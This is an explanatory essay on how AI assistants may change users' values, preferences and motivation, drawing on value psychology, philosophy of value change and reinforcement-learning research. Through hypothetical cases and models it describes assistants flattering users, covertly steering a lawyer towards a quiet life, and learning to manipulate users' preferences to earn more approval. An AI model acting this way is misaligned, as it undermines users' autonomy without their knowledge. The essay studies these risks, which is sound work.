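# How AI Systems Can Change Human Values and Motivation

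## What the concern is and how it differs from delusion and dependence

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about work, money, family and conscience. These assistants run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from vast amounts of human writing. Some users come to believe false things through using an assistant, and some find they cannot manage without it. These effects are now familiar, but assistants may also change, less visibly, what people care about, what they judge right, what they want and how hard they try, even when those people are neither deluded nor ill. Researchers have studied this under names including value drift, preference change and disempowerment.

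Suppose a furniture designer at a small workshop asks an assistant for career advice every week or so over several months. The assistant gives her correct salary figures, real vacancies and sensible steps towards promotion, and it dwells on pay and seniority because those are easy to compare. In January she cared much more about making good furniture than about income and rank. By autumn her priorities have reversed, and it shows in how she reads job advertisements, which friends she admires and what she hopes for her children. If asked, she says she has grown up a little. She has no false beliefs about her trade or herself. She sleeps well, sees her friends and could cancel her subscription without much trouble.

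Anthropic, which makes Claude, explains its own research with a similar example, in which a person deciding whether to leave a job begins to weigh titles and pay above the creative fulfilment they actually value. Neither example shows that such changes are common. Both describe a change in what a person values, which the terms "false belief" and "addiction" don't cover.

### Values, preferences, moral judgements and motivation

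The account of values that psychologists use most comes from Shalom Schwartz. His *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (2023) describes values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and guide a person's life. Honesty can matter at work, in sport and among friends, whereas an attitude concerns a particular object or situation. People use their values to judge actions, policies and each other, and they feel strongly when something threatens those values. The relative importance of a person's values guides action, because almost any choice serves some values and works against others. Going to church, for example, may express tradition and conformity but work against pleasure and novelty.

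Schwartz distinguishes ten broad values and arranges them in a circle. Power and achievement lie opposite universalism (concern for all people and for nature) and benevolence (concern for the people one knows). Self-direction and stimulation lie opposite security, conformity and tradition, and hedonism falls between stimulation and achievement. Steinert (2023), in *Psychology and Value*, reports from a range of studies that when one value becomes more important to a person, neighbouring values tend to become more important too, and opposing values less so. The designer has moved from self-direction, which covers creating things and choosing one's own goals, towards power and achievement. If she follows the usual pattern, benevolence and universalism will also become less important to her, though she never discussed them with the assistant.

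Researchers score values relative to each other because their order matters more than their level. Someone who rates every item 5 out of 6 has the same priorities as someone who rates every item 3, so researchers usually subtract a person's average rating from each of their scores. A value can therefore drop in the order while the person cares about it as much as ever. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, found this in an experiment with 200 American adults who wrote advice on real dilemmas from Reddit. Some first discussed a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, and the others read a fixed text written by AI. Compared with the readers, those who had the conversation moved towards personal interests by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the six-point scale, mostly because they gave more weight to success and status. Concern for others fell relative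 to other values, but its raw ratings hardly changed. Most of the effect had gone by the next task. Rahman and colleagues therefore distinguish a person's lasting order of values, which usually shifts over years, from the priorities active during one decision. In the designer's case, the lasting order has changed.

A preference is a ranking of particular options, such as this job over that one. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, extend the word to any mental process that makes a person like or dislike something, which would include motivation. The narrower sense is more useful for distinguishing things that can change separately. A moral judgement is a verdict that a particular act or person is right or wrong. Schwartz classes values as beliefs because they are convictions about what is desirable, whereas a factual belief is about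 how things are and can be mistaken. Motivation, in the behavioural science that Franklin and colleagues draw on, is what moves a person to start, continue or stop an activity.

Any one of these can change while the others stay put. Suppose that a large manufacturer offers the designer a post.

- **Belief.** She learns that the manufacturer plans to close its design studio. She now knows something new, and what matters to her is the same as before.
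- **Preference.** She comes to favour one of two equally good offers simply because she has talked about it more.
- **Moral judgement.** She decides that a colleague who left in the middle of a project did nothing wrong after all. She knows the same facts and values loyalty as much as she did, but she has a different view of what loyalty asks for in such a case.
- **Motivation.** She still ranks creative work first, yet she stops sketching in the evenings because an assistant produces passable drafts in seconds.
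- **Values.** She gives status more weight in one choice after another, including choices that have nothing to do with the offer.

A change in values will usually change some preferences and judgements too, but it is much less safe to infer a change in values from a change in preferences or judgements. Schwartz calls it "hazardous" to infer people's basic values from their opinions on specific matters, because several values may lie behind any one opinion. A person who names free speech as the most important goal for the country may be tolerant and open-minded, or may belong to an intolerant fringe group that fears the government. Small changes to survey questions can also affect the results. In one well-known survey of "materialist" values, researchers replaced an item about fighting rising prices with one about creating jobs, and the number of people who counted as materialists changed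 substantially. An experiment in which a chatbot changes people's verdicts on a few cases therefore shows a change in their moral judgements, but a broader measure is needed to show a change in their values.

### Delusion and dependence

The DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence", as quoted in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*. An ordinary false belief is not a delusion, because the person gives it up when the evidence turns against it. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, propose that chatbots feed delusions by a combination of mirroring a user's language, producing endless personal content, and being prone to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. The proposal is a framework for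 research, and its parts still need testing. Even if it is right, it explains how someone comes to hold a belief against the evidence, and the designer holds no such belief. She could accept every fact a friend showed her about the furniture trade and still put income first.

Dependence means having difficulty doing without the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes emotional dependence on a chatbot as intense need and craving, an unhealthy submission to it, self-deception and persistent bad feelings. It cites an estimate by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that about 0.15 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. Questionnaires for dependence on AI have a similar focus. One item in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, reads "I feel uneasy, anxious, or upset when I cannot use AI chatbots".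 The designer could truthfully disagree with that statement. Someone else might rely on an assistant for every email and timetable, feel lost when it is down, and still care about the same things as before.

In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) list "value and goal drift" as one of the ways chatbots may affect people over long periods, separate from emotional dependence, attachment, harm to mental health and the reinforcement of delusions. They define it as a shift in a person's higher-level goals, preferences and values under prolonged exposure, and they expect it to show only over a long stretch of someone's life.

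### Beliefs, value judgements and actions

Researchers at Anthropic, the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto make a finer division in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). The paper calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are inauthentic to their values, or their actions are out of line with those values. It follows Schwartz in defining values as deeper principles that shape a person's evaluations across situations, as opposed to passing preferences.

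They illustrate the framework with a person who must decide whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. In one version, an assistant leads the person to believe that the site is degraded scrubland when it is a forest with endangered species. This is a distorted belief, which correct information would fix. In another version, the person knows the facts and senses that the forest matters, but comes under unconscious pressure during the conversation to accept that economic needs should override environmental protection. The resulting value judgement is inauthentic, as it would be if the pressure favoured protecting the forest. In a third version, the person sees the facts clearly and values the forest, but is short of time and asks the assistant to draft a comment for the public consultation. If the person submits a draft that doesn't express their actual position, the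 action conflicts with their values, even though the values themselves are intact.

Sharma and colleagues do not count a change in behaviour or the loss of a skill as disempowerment in itself: someone who relies on satellite navigation and can no longer navigate by the stars has lost nothing they need to see the world accurately or act on their values. They also accept deference, such as children following their parents' guidance, as long as it does not lead to false beliefs, inauthentic judgements or actions that conflict with the person's own values. Because a transcript rarely reveals what someone values, they mostly look for disempowerment potential, the possibility that a conversation distorts a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They compare it with a visit to the doctor, where the doctor's expert standing and control over access to medicines always create the potential for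 harm, but whether harm follows depends on what the doctor does. In 1.5 million conversations with Claude, they found severe potential for each kind of distortion in fewer than one in a thousand.

The definition works best when a person's values stay the same. When the forest's defender gives in to pressure, their judgement is inauthentic because it clashes with their values. But if the pressure goes on for months and the person ends up caring less about nature everywhere, at home and on holiday as well as at the planning office, their new judgements match their new values and there is no longer a clash. The designer is in this position. Sharma and colleagues come close to the problem when they warn that small distortions compound, and that people may "lose themselves" over many years without noticing. Whether a settled change of this kind is a harm depends on how it came about, and the criteria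 for judging this are disputed.

These categories overlap in real conversations. Sharma and colleagues treat attachment and dependency as "amplifying factors", conditions that are not disempowering in themselves but may make disempowerment more likely. Someone who regards an assistant as a close friend or partner may put pleasing it ahead of their own interests, and someone who cannot get through the day without it may have stopped trusting their own judgement. Disempowerment potential became more common as these factors became more severe, but this correlation has other possible explanations. The same model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated both the attachment and the distortion from the same transcripts, which could inflate the link between them. People who have already handed over their decisions may also grow dependent as a result. Mental illness is another area of overlap because a person's mental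 health affects their capacity to hold accurate beliefs and to act on their values, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

### Why clinical measures would miss it

A doctor who examined the designer would find little to record. Mitchell and colleagues survey the questionnaires that researchers could use to follow people through long use of chatbots, and those that measure values are a separate category. Mental-health scales measure symptoms, well-being scales measure satisfaction and a sense of purpose, and the newer scales for chatbot use measure compulsion and unhealthy attachment. The designer's priorities could change without changing any of these scores, and some scores could even rise if the better-paid job turns out to be pleasant.

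Complaints are not a reliable signal either. People whose values have changed judge the change by their new values, so the designer will probably approve of her new priorities. She may also not notice the change. Steinert reports that people usually perceive their own values as stable, and Schwartz (2022) adds that values rarely become conscious in everyday decisions. They enter awareness mainly when two of them conflict. An assistant that settles such conflicts quickly might therefore remove one of the few occasions when people examine what they care about. *Boosting metacognition in entangled human-AI interaction to navigate cognitive-behavioral drift* (2026) uses the word "drift" for gradual shifts in belief, judgement and behaviour that users often do not notice and would not typically have arrived at alone.

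Users' opinions of the assistant are also a poor guide to how far their priorities have moved. Rahman and colleagues asked participants to rate the assistant on seven measures, including likeability, intelligence and trustworthiness. Among the 150 who had held a conversation, the seven ratings together accounted for 7.5 per cent of the variation in how far priorities moved. This was not statistically significant, although a sample of that size could miss a modest link. Sharma and colleagues found users who had acted on false beliefs and users who regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, but no case in which a user's value judgement had demonstrably gone wrong. They do not treat this as reassuring, because their method can detect harm only if the user recognises it and says so in the same conversation.

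Users would stay silent if their values had changed without their noticing, or if nothing had changed. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to measure values before and after a long period of use. They would also need a comparison group, because people's values change for ordinary reasons too. Steinert describes studies that found such changes in police recruits during their training, in business and psychology students, and most of all in Poles who had emigrated to Britain. Controlled studies of chatbots typically last a few weeks, according to Mitchell and colleagues.

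### How companies train an assistant on human approval

An assistant begins as a language model that has learned from a large collection of text how to continue a passage. Companies then train it to give the kind of answer people want. In the common procedure that Sharma and colleagues outline, people first judge the model's answers, typically by comparing two answers to the same question and marking the better one. Engineers use these choices to train a second model, the preference model, to predict which answers people will approve of. The assistant then produces many answers, and the preference model scores each of them. After each round, the training software alters the assistant slightly to make the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. This process is called reinforcement learning, and the score is the reward. Companies now add other training material, including examples that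 AI systems generate from a written set of principles, but human feedback still plays a central part.

Sharma and colleagues point out that human feedback can encourage sycophancy and that most feedback datasets record short-term preferences, which may differ from what is good for people in the long run. Mitchell and colleagues similarly object that current methods consider only immediate preferences and ignore how preferences may deteriorate over time. In the designer's case, a rater would rightly have approved of nearly every answer, since each was accurate and useful. The designer's values changed through the cumulative effect of the answers, which scoring each one separately cannot measure. A training method may therefore fail to detect changes in people's values, but that does not mean it rewards the system for causing them.

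Some forms of training may reward an AI system for changing its users, which could affect their values and motivation. A chatbot could also change people's values by persuading them in conversation. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that the moral judgements a chatbot had shifted were still different 14 days later. People may also take their moral questions to an assistant that flatters them, keep wanting an AI's company after the pleasure has faded, or lose interest in work that a machine can do for them without effort. A slant too slight to matter in one conversation may add up when a few systems talk to much of a society.

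## When a change in someone's values is corruption

Becoming a parent, moving abroad, making a close friend or losing an argument can change what a person cares about. The glossary entry *value change* from IPBES, the intergovernmental body on biodiversity, lists schooling, social practices, pressure to conform and personal shocks among the ordinary causes. Most of these involve influence from other people, and hardly anyone would want to grow up without it. An assistant can therefore influence what its users value without wronging them. Value corruption is a change in values that harms the person or society because of how it came about, and philosophers disagree about which processes make a change harmful.

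### Ammann's Value Change Problem

The researcher Nora Ammann calls this the Value Change Problem. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop paper, states it in three premises: human values are malleable, some changes in them are legitimate and others are not, and AI systems are increasingly able to affect how people's values develop. If all three hold, developers have to make sure their systems neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones.

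For the first premise, Ammann argues that nobody can have considered every situation in advance. When reliable contraception raised new questions about sex and marriage, people had to form values that they had not held before. A critic might answer that people's underlying values stay the same. Someone who loses interest in a yellow box on learning that it no longer contains chocolates still values chocolate. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, considers a similar case, in which a person who prefers rollercoasters at twenty and steam trains at ninety may have wanted physical pleasure all along. But it is hard to say which underlying value stays the same when someone who does not want children adopts one and then puts the child first. Ammann adds that a critic can always posit a deeper value, such as pleasure, but a value that fits every possible change cannot help predict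 what a person will come to love.

Parenthood is also a standard example of a transformative experience. In *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, Paul (2019) defines this as an experience that permanently changes what a person cares about and is so new that they cannot know beforehand what it is like. She imagines Dracula offering to turn someone into a vampire. The vampires all recommend it, but the bite may have twisted their desires, and nobody can find out what the life is like without accepting. Paul argues that people therefore cannot make this choice by imagining the life ahead of them. In *Transformative Experience*, a review of Paul's book, Bykvist (2015) calls the conclusion surprising because it seems quite rational to turn Dracula down. If an assistant could change its users this deeply, their consent at the outset would not be fully informed, and their satisfaction afterwards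 would be unreliable evidence that the change was good, since the change itself may have produced it.

The second premise is about how a change happens, and Ammann illustrates it with three people who come to love jazz. Daniel is bored by it at first but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely and going to concerts. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love it. Both end up with the same taste, so whatever is wrong in Elsa's case must be in the process. Ammann proposes that a change is more legitimate the more the person directed it and the more they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. The third person, Finley, falls in between. A recommender system, the software that picks what a platform shows each user, keeps showing Finley jazz videos until the interest becomes an obsession. Nobody forced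 Finley to watch, but Finley had not gone looking for jazz either, and compulsive viewing may have made it harder to step back. Ammann offers the criterion as a starting point that still needs to be tested on harder cases such as parenting and education.

Daniel is what the philosopher Agnes Callard calls an aspirant. Her *Proleptic Reasons* (2016) describes people who take up a pursuit before they can fully see its value, aware that their appreciation is defective and wanting to improve it. *The Problem of Self-Creation* (Callard 2018) adapts a puzzle from Galen Strawson about how anyone can do this. If Daniel's new value follows from his old ones, he has only worked out what he was already committed to. If it doesn't, it seems to be something that happened to him. Callard answers that aspirants take their standard from the person they are trying to become, whom they understand badly at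 first and better as they go on. Parents, teachers and lovers can assist the aspirant's own work but do not replace it. An assistant could help Daniel in the same way, by suggesting recordings and explaining what to listen for.

Ammann supports the third premise by comparing AI to the many other outside influences that affect how values develop. The direct evidence is weaker, since the shift in priorities that Rahman and colleagues found was mostly short-lived.

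### Four tests on one case

Suppose a lawyer wants to become a partner in her firm. Most evenings for a year, she talks to an AI assistant about her workload. It tells her nothing false, but it responds warmly when she mentions sleep, gardening or old friends, and when she mentions promotion it tends to bring up the downsides of a demanding career. She does not notice the pattern. By the end of the year she prefers a quiet life, takes a part-time job in a small town and is happy there.

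The lawyer is in much the same position as Finley under Ammann's criterion of self-determination. She could have closed the app on any evening, but she did not choose the direction of the change and could not question a slant she had not noticed. The result is mixed, which seems right. The criterion works less well for changes that people neither direct nor can reverse, such as those that follow an unplanned pregnancy, because many of these seem unobjectionable. The ability to correct course also doesn't help if the change removes the wish to use it. The lawyer was as free to stop in the tenth month as in the first, but by then she saw no reason to. Anyone applying the criterion would have to look at the early months, when she would still have objected to the change.

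Another test is whether the person endorses the change after reflection. Suppose a friend shows the lawyer the pattern in the transcripts, and after thinking about it for a week, she says she is glad it happened. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed a similar test for nudges, which steer people's choices without removing any options. Under their test, a nudge is acceptable if it leaves people better off as judged by themselves. Pettigrew imagines that he is firmly opposed to adopting a child, and that his government wears him down with subliminal messages and emotional blackmail. He adopts, comes to love the child and, when he learns about the methods, is happy that the government used them. The government passes the test, though it has plainly not respected his autonomy. Telling him the truth makes no difference, because the methods produced the love that leads him to approve of them.

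Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, accepts that the test is ambiguous when a nudge creates the preferences people later use to judge it. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, conclude that the test gives no single answer for transformative experiences, because people might be happy with either choice; the lawyer, for example, might have been just as glad to be a partner.

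A person's endorsement of her new values can be misleading even when nobody has manipulated her. In *Sour grapes*, Elster (2016) discusses the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox thinks he loses nothing by going without them, but he thinks so only because he was convinced that he would never get them. Elster calls such preferences adaptive, and argues that it is difficult to justify a distribution of goods by appealing to preferences that the distribution produced. If the lawyer's firm rarely promotes women, the assistant may have helped her to stop wanting what the firm was unfairly withholding. Her contentment would be real, but it would be poor evidence that nothing had gone wrong.

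Relying on the earlier self's opinion instead creates the opposite problem. The ambitious lawyer would have rejected the quiet life, but many contented parents would once have rejected parenthood. Callard points out that people can only endorse what they already value, so letting the earlier self veto changes would block most growth. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) treats a person making a choice as a group of past, present and future selves, and takes the value of an option to be a weighted average of what it is worth to each of them.

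Suppose the ambitious lawyer rates partnership at 10 and the quiet life at 4, and her later self would rate them at 3 and 8. With equal weights, partnership wins by 6.5 to 6. If the later self has 60 per cent of the weight, the quiet life wins by 6.4 to 5.8. The result depends on the weights, and it is not obvious how to set them. The method would also be bad at detecting manipulation, which Pettigrew did not design it to do. If the assistant made the later self enthusiastic enough to rate the quiet life at 12, the quiet life would win easily even with equal weights.

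Franklin and colleagues distinguish meta-preferences, which concern what people want their preferences to be, from preference-change preferences, which concern how people want their preferences to form. Pettigrew's character Giang has both. He values seriousness in everything, would like to value frivolity a little more, and knows that spending time with his friend Gail would gradually bring this about. The lawyer might have said at the start that she would let arguments and experience change her, but not a slant she couldn't see. The assistant wronged her by that standard, however much she likes the result. The same standard gives the right answer in the adoption case, since Pettigrew would have objected to blackmail beforehand.

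However, most people have never considered how they would want software to influence them, and the lawyer may have had no view for the assistant to violate. If she did have one, it could have changed along with her other preferences, as Pettigrew observes second-order preferences can, and she might now say that she likes gentle steering. Some people's standards are also troubling. If Elsa had wanted the cult to mould her, its influence would pass the test. One remedy would be to consult idealised preferences, the ones a person would have with full information and time to think calmly. Franklin and colleagues reply that the demand for calm is itself a meta-preference, which someone who trusts their feelings more than their deliberations may not share. They also warn that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference.

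The last of the four tests compares the lawyer with the person she would have been without the assistant, a comparison that some researchers also use when designing AI systems. If she would have stayed ambitious, the assistant changed her, but Daniel's friend also changed him by taking him to his first concert. Her life without AI isn't a neutral standard either, because other influences would have shaped it. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Aneri, is thinking of joining the police and knows that the job would probably make her value conformity more. Similarly, the culture of the lawyer's firm may have shaped her ambition as much as the assistant shaped her later calm. Under this test, an assistant that persuaded a resigned woman to want more for herself would count as corrupting her, while a manipulative assistant would not count as corrupting a user who was going to change anyway. Nobody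 can observe the life a user would have had without AI, and it will become harder to estimate as fewer people live without it.

None of the four is enough alone, but self-determination and preference-change preferences are more useful for detecting corruption. Both concern how a person's values changed, and later contentment does not alter that. If an assistant used methods that the lawyer could not see and would have refused, her happiness in the small town does not excuse them.

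### The harm of keeping values fixed

A developer worried about this might build an assistant that holds the lawyer to the ambitions she declared when she signed up. One weekend she visits a friend in the country and begins to suspect that there is something in that life she has never understood. The assistant reminds her of her five-year plan and fills her next three weekends with networking. It does what she asked without deceiving or pressuring her, but it may prevent a change that she would have directed herself. Aspirants are especially vulnerable to this because they pursue things that their present preferences do not yet support. For example, an assistant that served Daniel's existing tastes as well as possible would not have sent him to a second jazz concert.

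Ammann considers it a harm in itself to keep people from exploring new things to value. A society that did this systematically would restrict their freedom, even if it left them free to pursue what they already wanted. She also extends John Stuart Mill's argument that people have so often been wrong about what is right or valuable that they should protect their ability to change their minds. Pettigrew similarly objects to the theory that a rational person should choose the best plan by their present preferences and then follow it to the letter. Under that theory, it would always be irrational to act on a new preference, and he sees no reason why "the dead hand of the past" should have so tight a grip.

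The usual methods of aligning AI with human preferences run into the same difficulty. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that these methods assume static preferences, and that it is unclear what it means to align AI with someone whose preferences change. They propose that developers aim for the ideal of a good assistant, much as people judge doctors and teachers by the standards of their role and not only by what a patient or pupil wants at that moment.

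*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, 2026) presents a mathematical model of the danger. Each simulated person has a set of values, V, and an assistant that estimates them as M. At every step, the estimate moves a fraction λ of the way towards the person's current values. The person's values move a fraction α of the way towards the estimate and a fraction w of the way towards E, the values that best fit current social conditions. Neighbours and chance also affect the person's values. Because the estimate is an average of the person's past values, the assistant always pulls the person's values back towards what they used to be.

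Suppose that conditions drift at a steady speed v and that neighbours change at the same rate as each other. Leaving chance aside, the rules then imply that people trail behind conditions by a constant distance:

distance = (v / w) × (1 + α / λ)

If the assistant has no influence, α is zero and the distance is v / w. If α is 0.2 and λ is 0.05, the distance is five times as great. It shrinks as the assistant learns faster and grows as its influence gets stronger. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that assistants with a fixed strength of alignment can lock people into outdated values, and that more adaptive assistants would reduce the risk. They also describe a "trust trap", which arises because people in the model use an assistant more when its estimate matches their values more closely. A person's values and the assistant's estimate can therefore continue to match each other while neither fits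 the world around them.

The model assumes that assistants draw people towards their past and that one set of values fits the times best. Its results follow from these assumptions and are not evidence about real users. Falling behind the times is not always bad, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting social change can be a moral necessity. If a society were drifting towards cruelty, an assistant that slowed the change in its users' values would be helping them.

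### How simple measures narrow what people value

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes another way people can lose the ability to develop their values, which he calls value collapse. What people value affects what they notice, so someone who values curiosity is quicker to see it in others. When people express a value as a number, they separate more sharply what deserves attention from what doesn't. Students and teachers who concentrate on average grades pay less attention to wisdom, curiosity or a sense of civic duty, which grades capture poorly. People who stop looking beyond the number can no longer discover what it leaves out and correct it, and it comes to dominate their decisions. The same could happen with step counts and health, or with "likes" and friendship.

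This could explain what happened to the furniture designer. Her assistant's comparisons of pay and seniority were accurate, but together they may have taught her to look for what appears in a salary table.

Ammann uses Nguyen's argument to explain how AI could prevent legitimate change. Her main example is a system that screens job applications. A human recruiter who reads an unusual application may realise that the firm needs a different kind of person from the one it advertised for. A system that scores applicants on the firm's existing criteria passes over that application more reliably than a tired recruiter would. The firm gets more of the applicants it asked for, but has fewer chances to discover that it wanted a different kind. Ammann expects similar losses in private life if people let assistants choose their hobbies and communities to suit the values they already have.

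The argument relies on examples and does not show how often or how much measures narrow people's values. Measures are also useful. Grades, for example, let a school compare a pupil's work in mathematics and history. Ammann accepts that people could adopt a measure and still find other ways to notice its mistakes. An assistant that talks in ordinary language might even help. In another of her examples, a man is more likely to come to love poetry if a friend describes in detail what is marvellous about it than if she calls it an effective way to get pleasure. An assistant could give him either that kind of description or a reading target and a progress bar.

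### Whether one view's corruption is another's progress

A sceptic may doubt that these judgements are more than preferences for certain values, and argue that people call a change corruption when they dislike the result. A monk might think the lawyer had grown wise, while her former colleagues might think she had wasted her talent. Reformers and traditionalists disagree in the same way about most large moral changes in history.

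The best reply is that people can judge how a change came about without agreeing on whether the resulting values are good. Someone with no opinion about jazz can still object to what the cult did to Elsa. The monk can approve of a quiet life and still think it wrong to bring someone to it by a method she could not detect. The reply also allows ordinary moral criticism, because a person's values can become worse through a legitimate change, as when they reason freely to a cruel view.

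The sceptic can answer that self-determination is a contested value, which liberal societies prize more than communities that teach obedience do. Ammann responds with John Rawls's idea of choosing the rules of a society without knowing what position one will have in it. People who did not know which values they would hold would want protection against anyone who might secretly replace those values. A strict believer has as much reason as a liberal to fear an assistant that wears away her convictions without her noticing, and she can want this protection without ranking freedom above faith.

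This answers the sceptic where the influence is hidden or overwhelming. It helps less with the upbringing of children, because every community shapes their values before they can direct or question the process. Ammann also accepts that her standard would forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless the button somehow worked through a process that was legitimate for each person it changed. People who care more about ending war than about how everyone came to want peace will disagree with her.

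## How training can reward a system for changing its users

A company can change its users' values by methods the users would have refused, even if nobody at the company wants to. This can happen when the company trains a system by reinforcement learning and the reward depends on how people react.

Take the lawyer whose assistant steered her towards a quiet life. Nobody need have chosen that slant. Suppose that the company rewards the assistant for every thumbs-up a user gives over several months, and that contented users give more of them than ambitious users, whose problems are harder to solve. Training could then go as follows:

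1. The assistant's answers vary by chance. When users mention promotion, some answers dwell on the downsides of a demanding career and others don't.
2. Some users who read about the downsides gradually come to want less from work. They become easier to please and give more thumbs-up in later conversations.
3. The training software credits the earlier answers with part of that later approval, and alters the assistant to make similar answers more likely.
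4. The company repeats the process with many more users, and the slant grows.

The assistant does not need a plan for this or a concept of ambition. The training software treats the user as part of the environment, so the assistant can earn its reward by changing the user, much as a program that learns chess earns its reward by changing the board. The assistant could also earn more thumbs-up by giving better advice, but the software reinforces whatever raises the reward. Good advice for an ambitious lawyer is hard to produce, so changing what she wants may be easier.

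*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) analyses the same structure in systems that choose news articles. Such a recommender receives data only on what people click, with no direct measure of their opinions. But an article can change a reader's opinions, which affect what the reader clicks on next. Because training rewards clicks, it can teach a recommender to change opinions if its choices affect them and the change brings more clicks, though a particular system may never learn to do this.

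### Influence incentives and side effects

Micah Carroll, an AI researcher at Berkeley, distinguishes two ways a system can change people. An influence incentive exists when the training objective gives the system more reward for changing the person it serves. An influence side effect is a change that the system causes but its objective doesn't reward. Television, for example, changed how people produce and consume information, though no process rewarded it for doing so. The lawyer's assistant had an influence incentive, because the lawyer gave more thumbs-up when she was content. The furniture designer's priorities may have shifted only as a side effect of her assistant's comparisons of pay and seniority.

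A system that has learned to exploit its influence on users' preferences can look the same from the outside as one that has not. Kasirzadeh and Evans propose comparing the system with what the same training would have produced if its actions could not affect people's preferences. If the two behave differently, the first has learned to exploit its influence. Researchers can run this comparison in a simulation, but a company can't run it on real users, because its product can affect their preferences.

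Carroll drew the distinction in reply to Ammann. Ammann's *Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)* describes a firm that tries to predict what its customers will choose. Any such firm can learn from past data, but one with a lot of influence can also steer customers towards the choices it predicted, which researchers call performative prediction. Ammann expects this to simplify people's values, because simple values are easier to predict and firms profit from predictable customers. For example, an assistant that orders someone's meals could make its predictions more accurate by narrowing their tastes until they always want a burger and fries.

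In a comment on the post, Carroll objected that a system with an incentive to change people need not make them more predictable. It might do better with users whose tastes change constantly, as long as they respond eagerly to whatever it offers. Most recommenders at the time picked the item a person was most likely to engage with at that moment. They tended to narrow what audiences watched, but Carroll regarded this as a side effect. He also argued that the theory of performative prediction covers only one step, while values change over many interactions, which reinforcement learning can account for. The theory also focuses attention on firms that deliberately pursue profit at their customers' expense, but a wholly benevolent firm would have the same problem, because nobody knows how to write an objective that permits every legitimate change of values and no illegitimate one.

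Ammann agreed with most of this, but replied that the answer depends on what counts as part of the system. A recommender may optimize only for the next click, while the company that tunes it and the market the company competes in push in a consistent direction over years.

Carroll's account better explains how a single system can learn to change people, because it does not depend on the firm's motives or on predictability. Ammann's reply also matters, because companies compare versions of their products and keep the ones that do well. A company that kept whichever assistant had the most satisfied users after six months could select one that changes people, even if no version had been trained to look beyond a single answer.

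Firms may also steer people on purpose. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes "preference laundering", in which a personalised system appears to serve its users' preferences while gradually shifting them in commercially or politically valuable directions.

### A model in which preferences change

The usual mathematics of reinforcement learning assumes that one fixed reward function scores everything the system does. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop this assumption. Their model, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, has five parts:

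- S, the possible states of the outside world;
- Θ, the possible cognitive states of the person, which include preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person judges what the AI does;
- A, the actions open to the AI;
- T, the probabilities of the next world state and the next cognitive state, given the present ones and the AI's action;
- R_θ, a reward function for each cognitive state θ, which gives the score that a person in that state would assign to each action.

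An AI's actions can change a person's cognitive state, and a person in a different state may score the same action differently. By definition, an objective contains an influence incentive if every policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns the maximum reward makes the person's cognitive state develop differently than it would if the AI always did nothing.

The model also shows why "do what the person wants" can be an incomplete instruction. A situation is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best according to all the reward functions the person could come to have. The designer has to decide whose judgement counts, and there are several ways of doing so. The *real-time reward* scores each action by the person's cognitive state at that moment:

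real-time reward = R_θ₀(a₀) + R_θ₁(a₁) + R_θ₂(a₂) + …

The *initial reward* scores every action by the state in which the person began:

initial reward = R_θ₀(a₀) + R_θ₀(a₁) + R_θ₀(a₂) + …

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the difference with Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100 and being left alone at 10. Being shown them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates seeing more at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the system stops showing them, he returns to his natural state.

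Under the real-time reward, the first push earns −100 because Bob still judges it by his original preferences. Every later push earns 100. Over n steps, pushing every time earns a total of 100 × (n − 2), while doing nothing earns 10 × n.

| Steps | Show conspiracies every time | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

Influencing Bob yields more total reward over any period longer than two steps. A stronger objection from him would only delay this. If he gave the first push −1,000, influence would yield more from the thirteenth step on, because his original self objects only once and his converted self approves at every step after that. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a class of cases where the AI can permanently change a person from one reward function to another. If the change raises the average reward in the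 long run, there is some period over which making the change yields more reward than not making it. Recommenders that learn from clicks over many visits have a similar objective, since each click reflects what the person wants at the time.

The claim that the system was right to convert Bob if he ends up much happier assumes that the scores of his different selves can be added and compared. Philosophers dispute this, as Pettigrew's weighted average of selves showed. The scores may also be unreliable. If the original Bob could score his objection more strongly to outweigh his later approval, the converted Bob could score his approval more strongly in turn, with no obvious place to stop.

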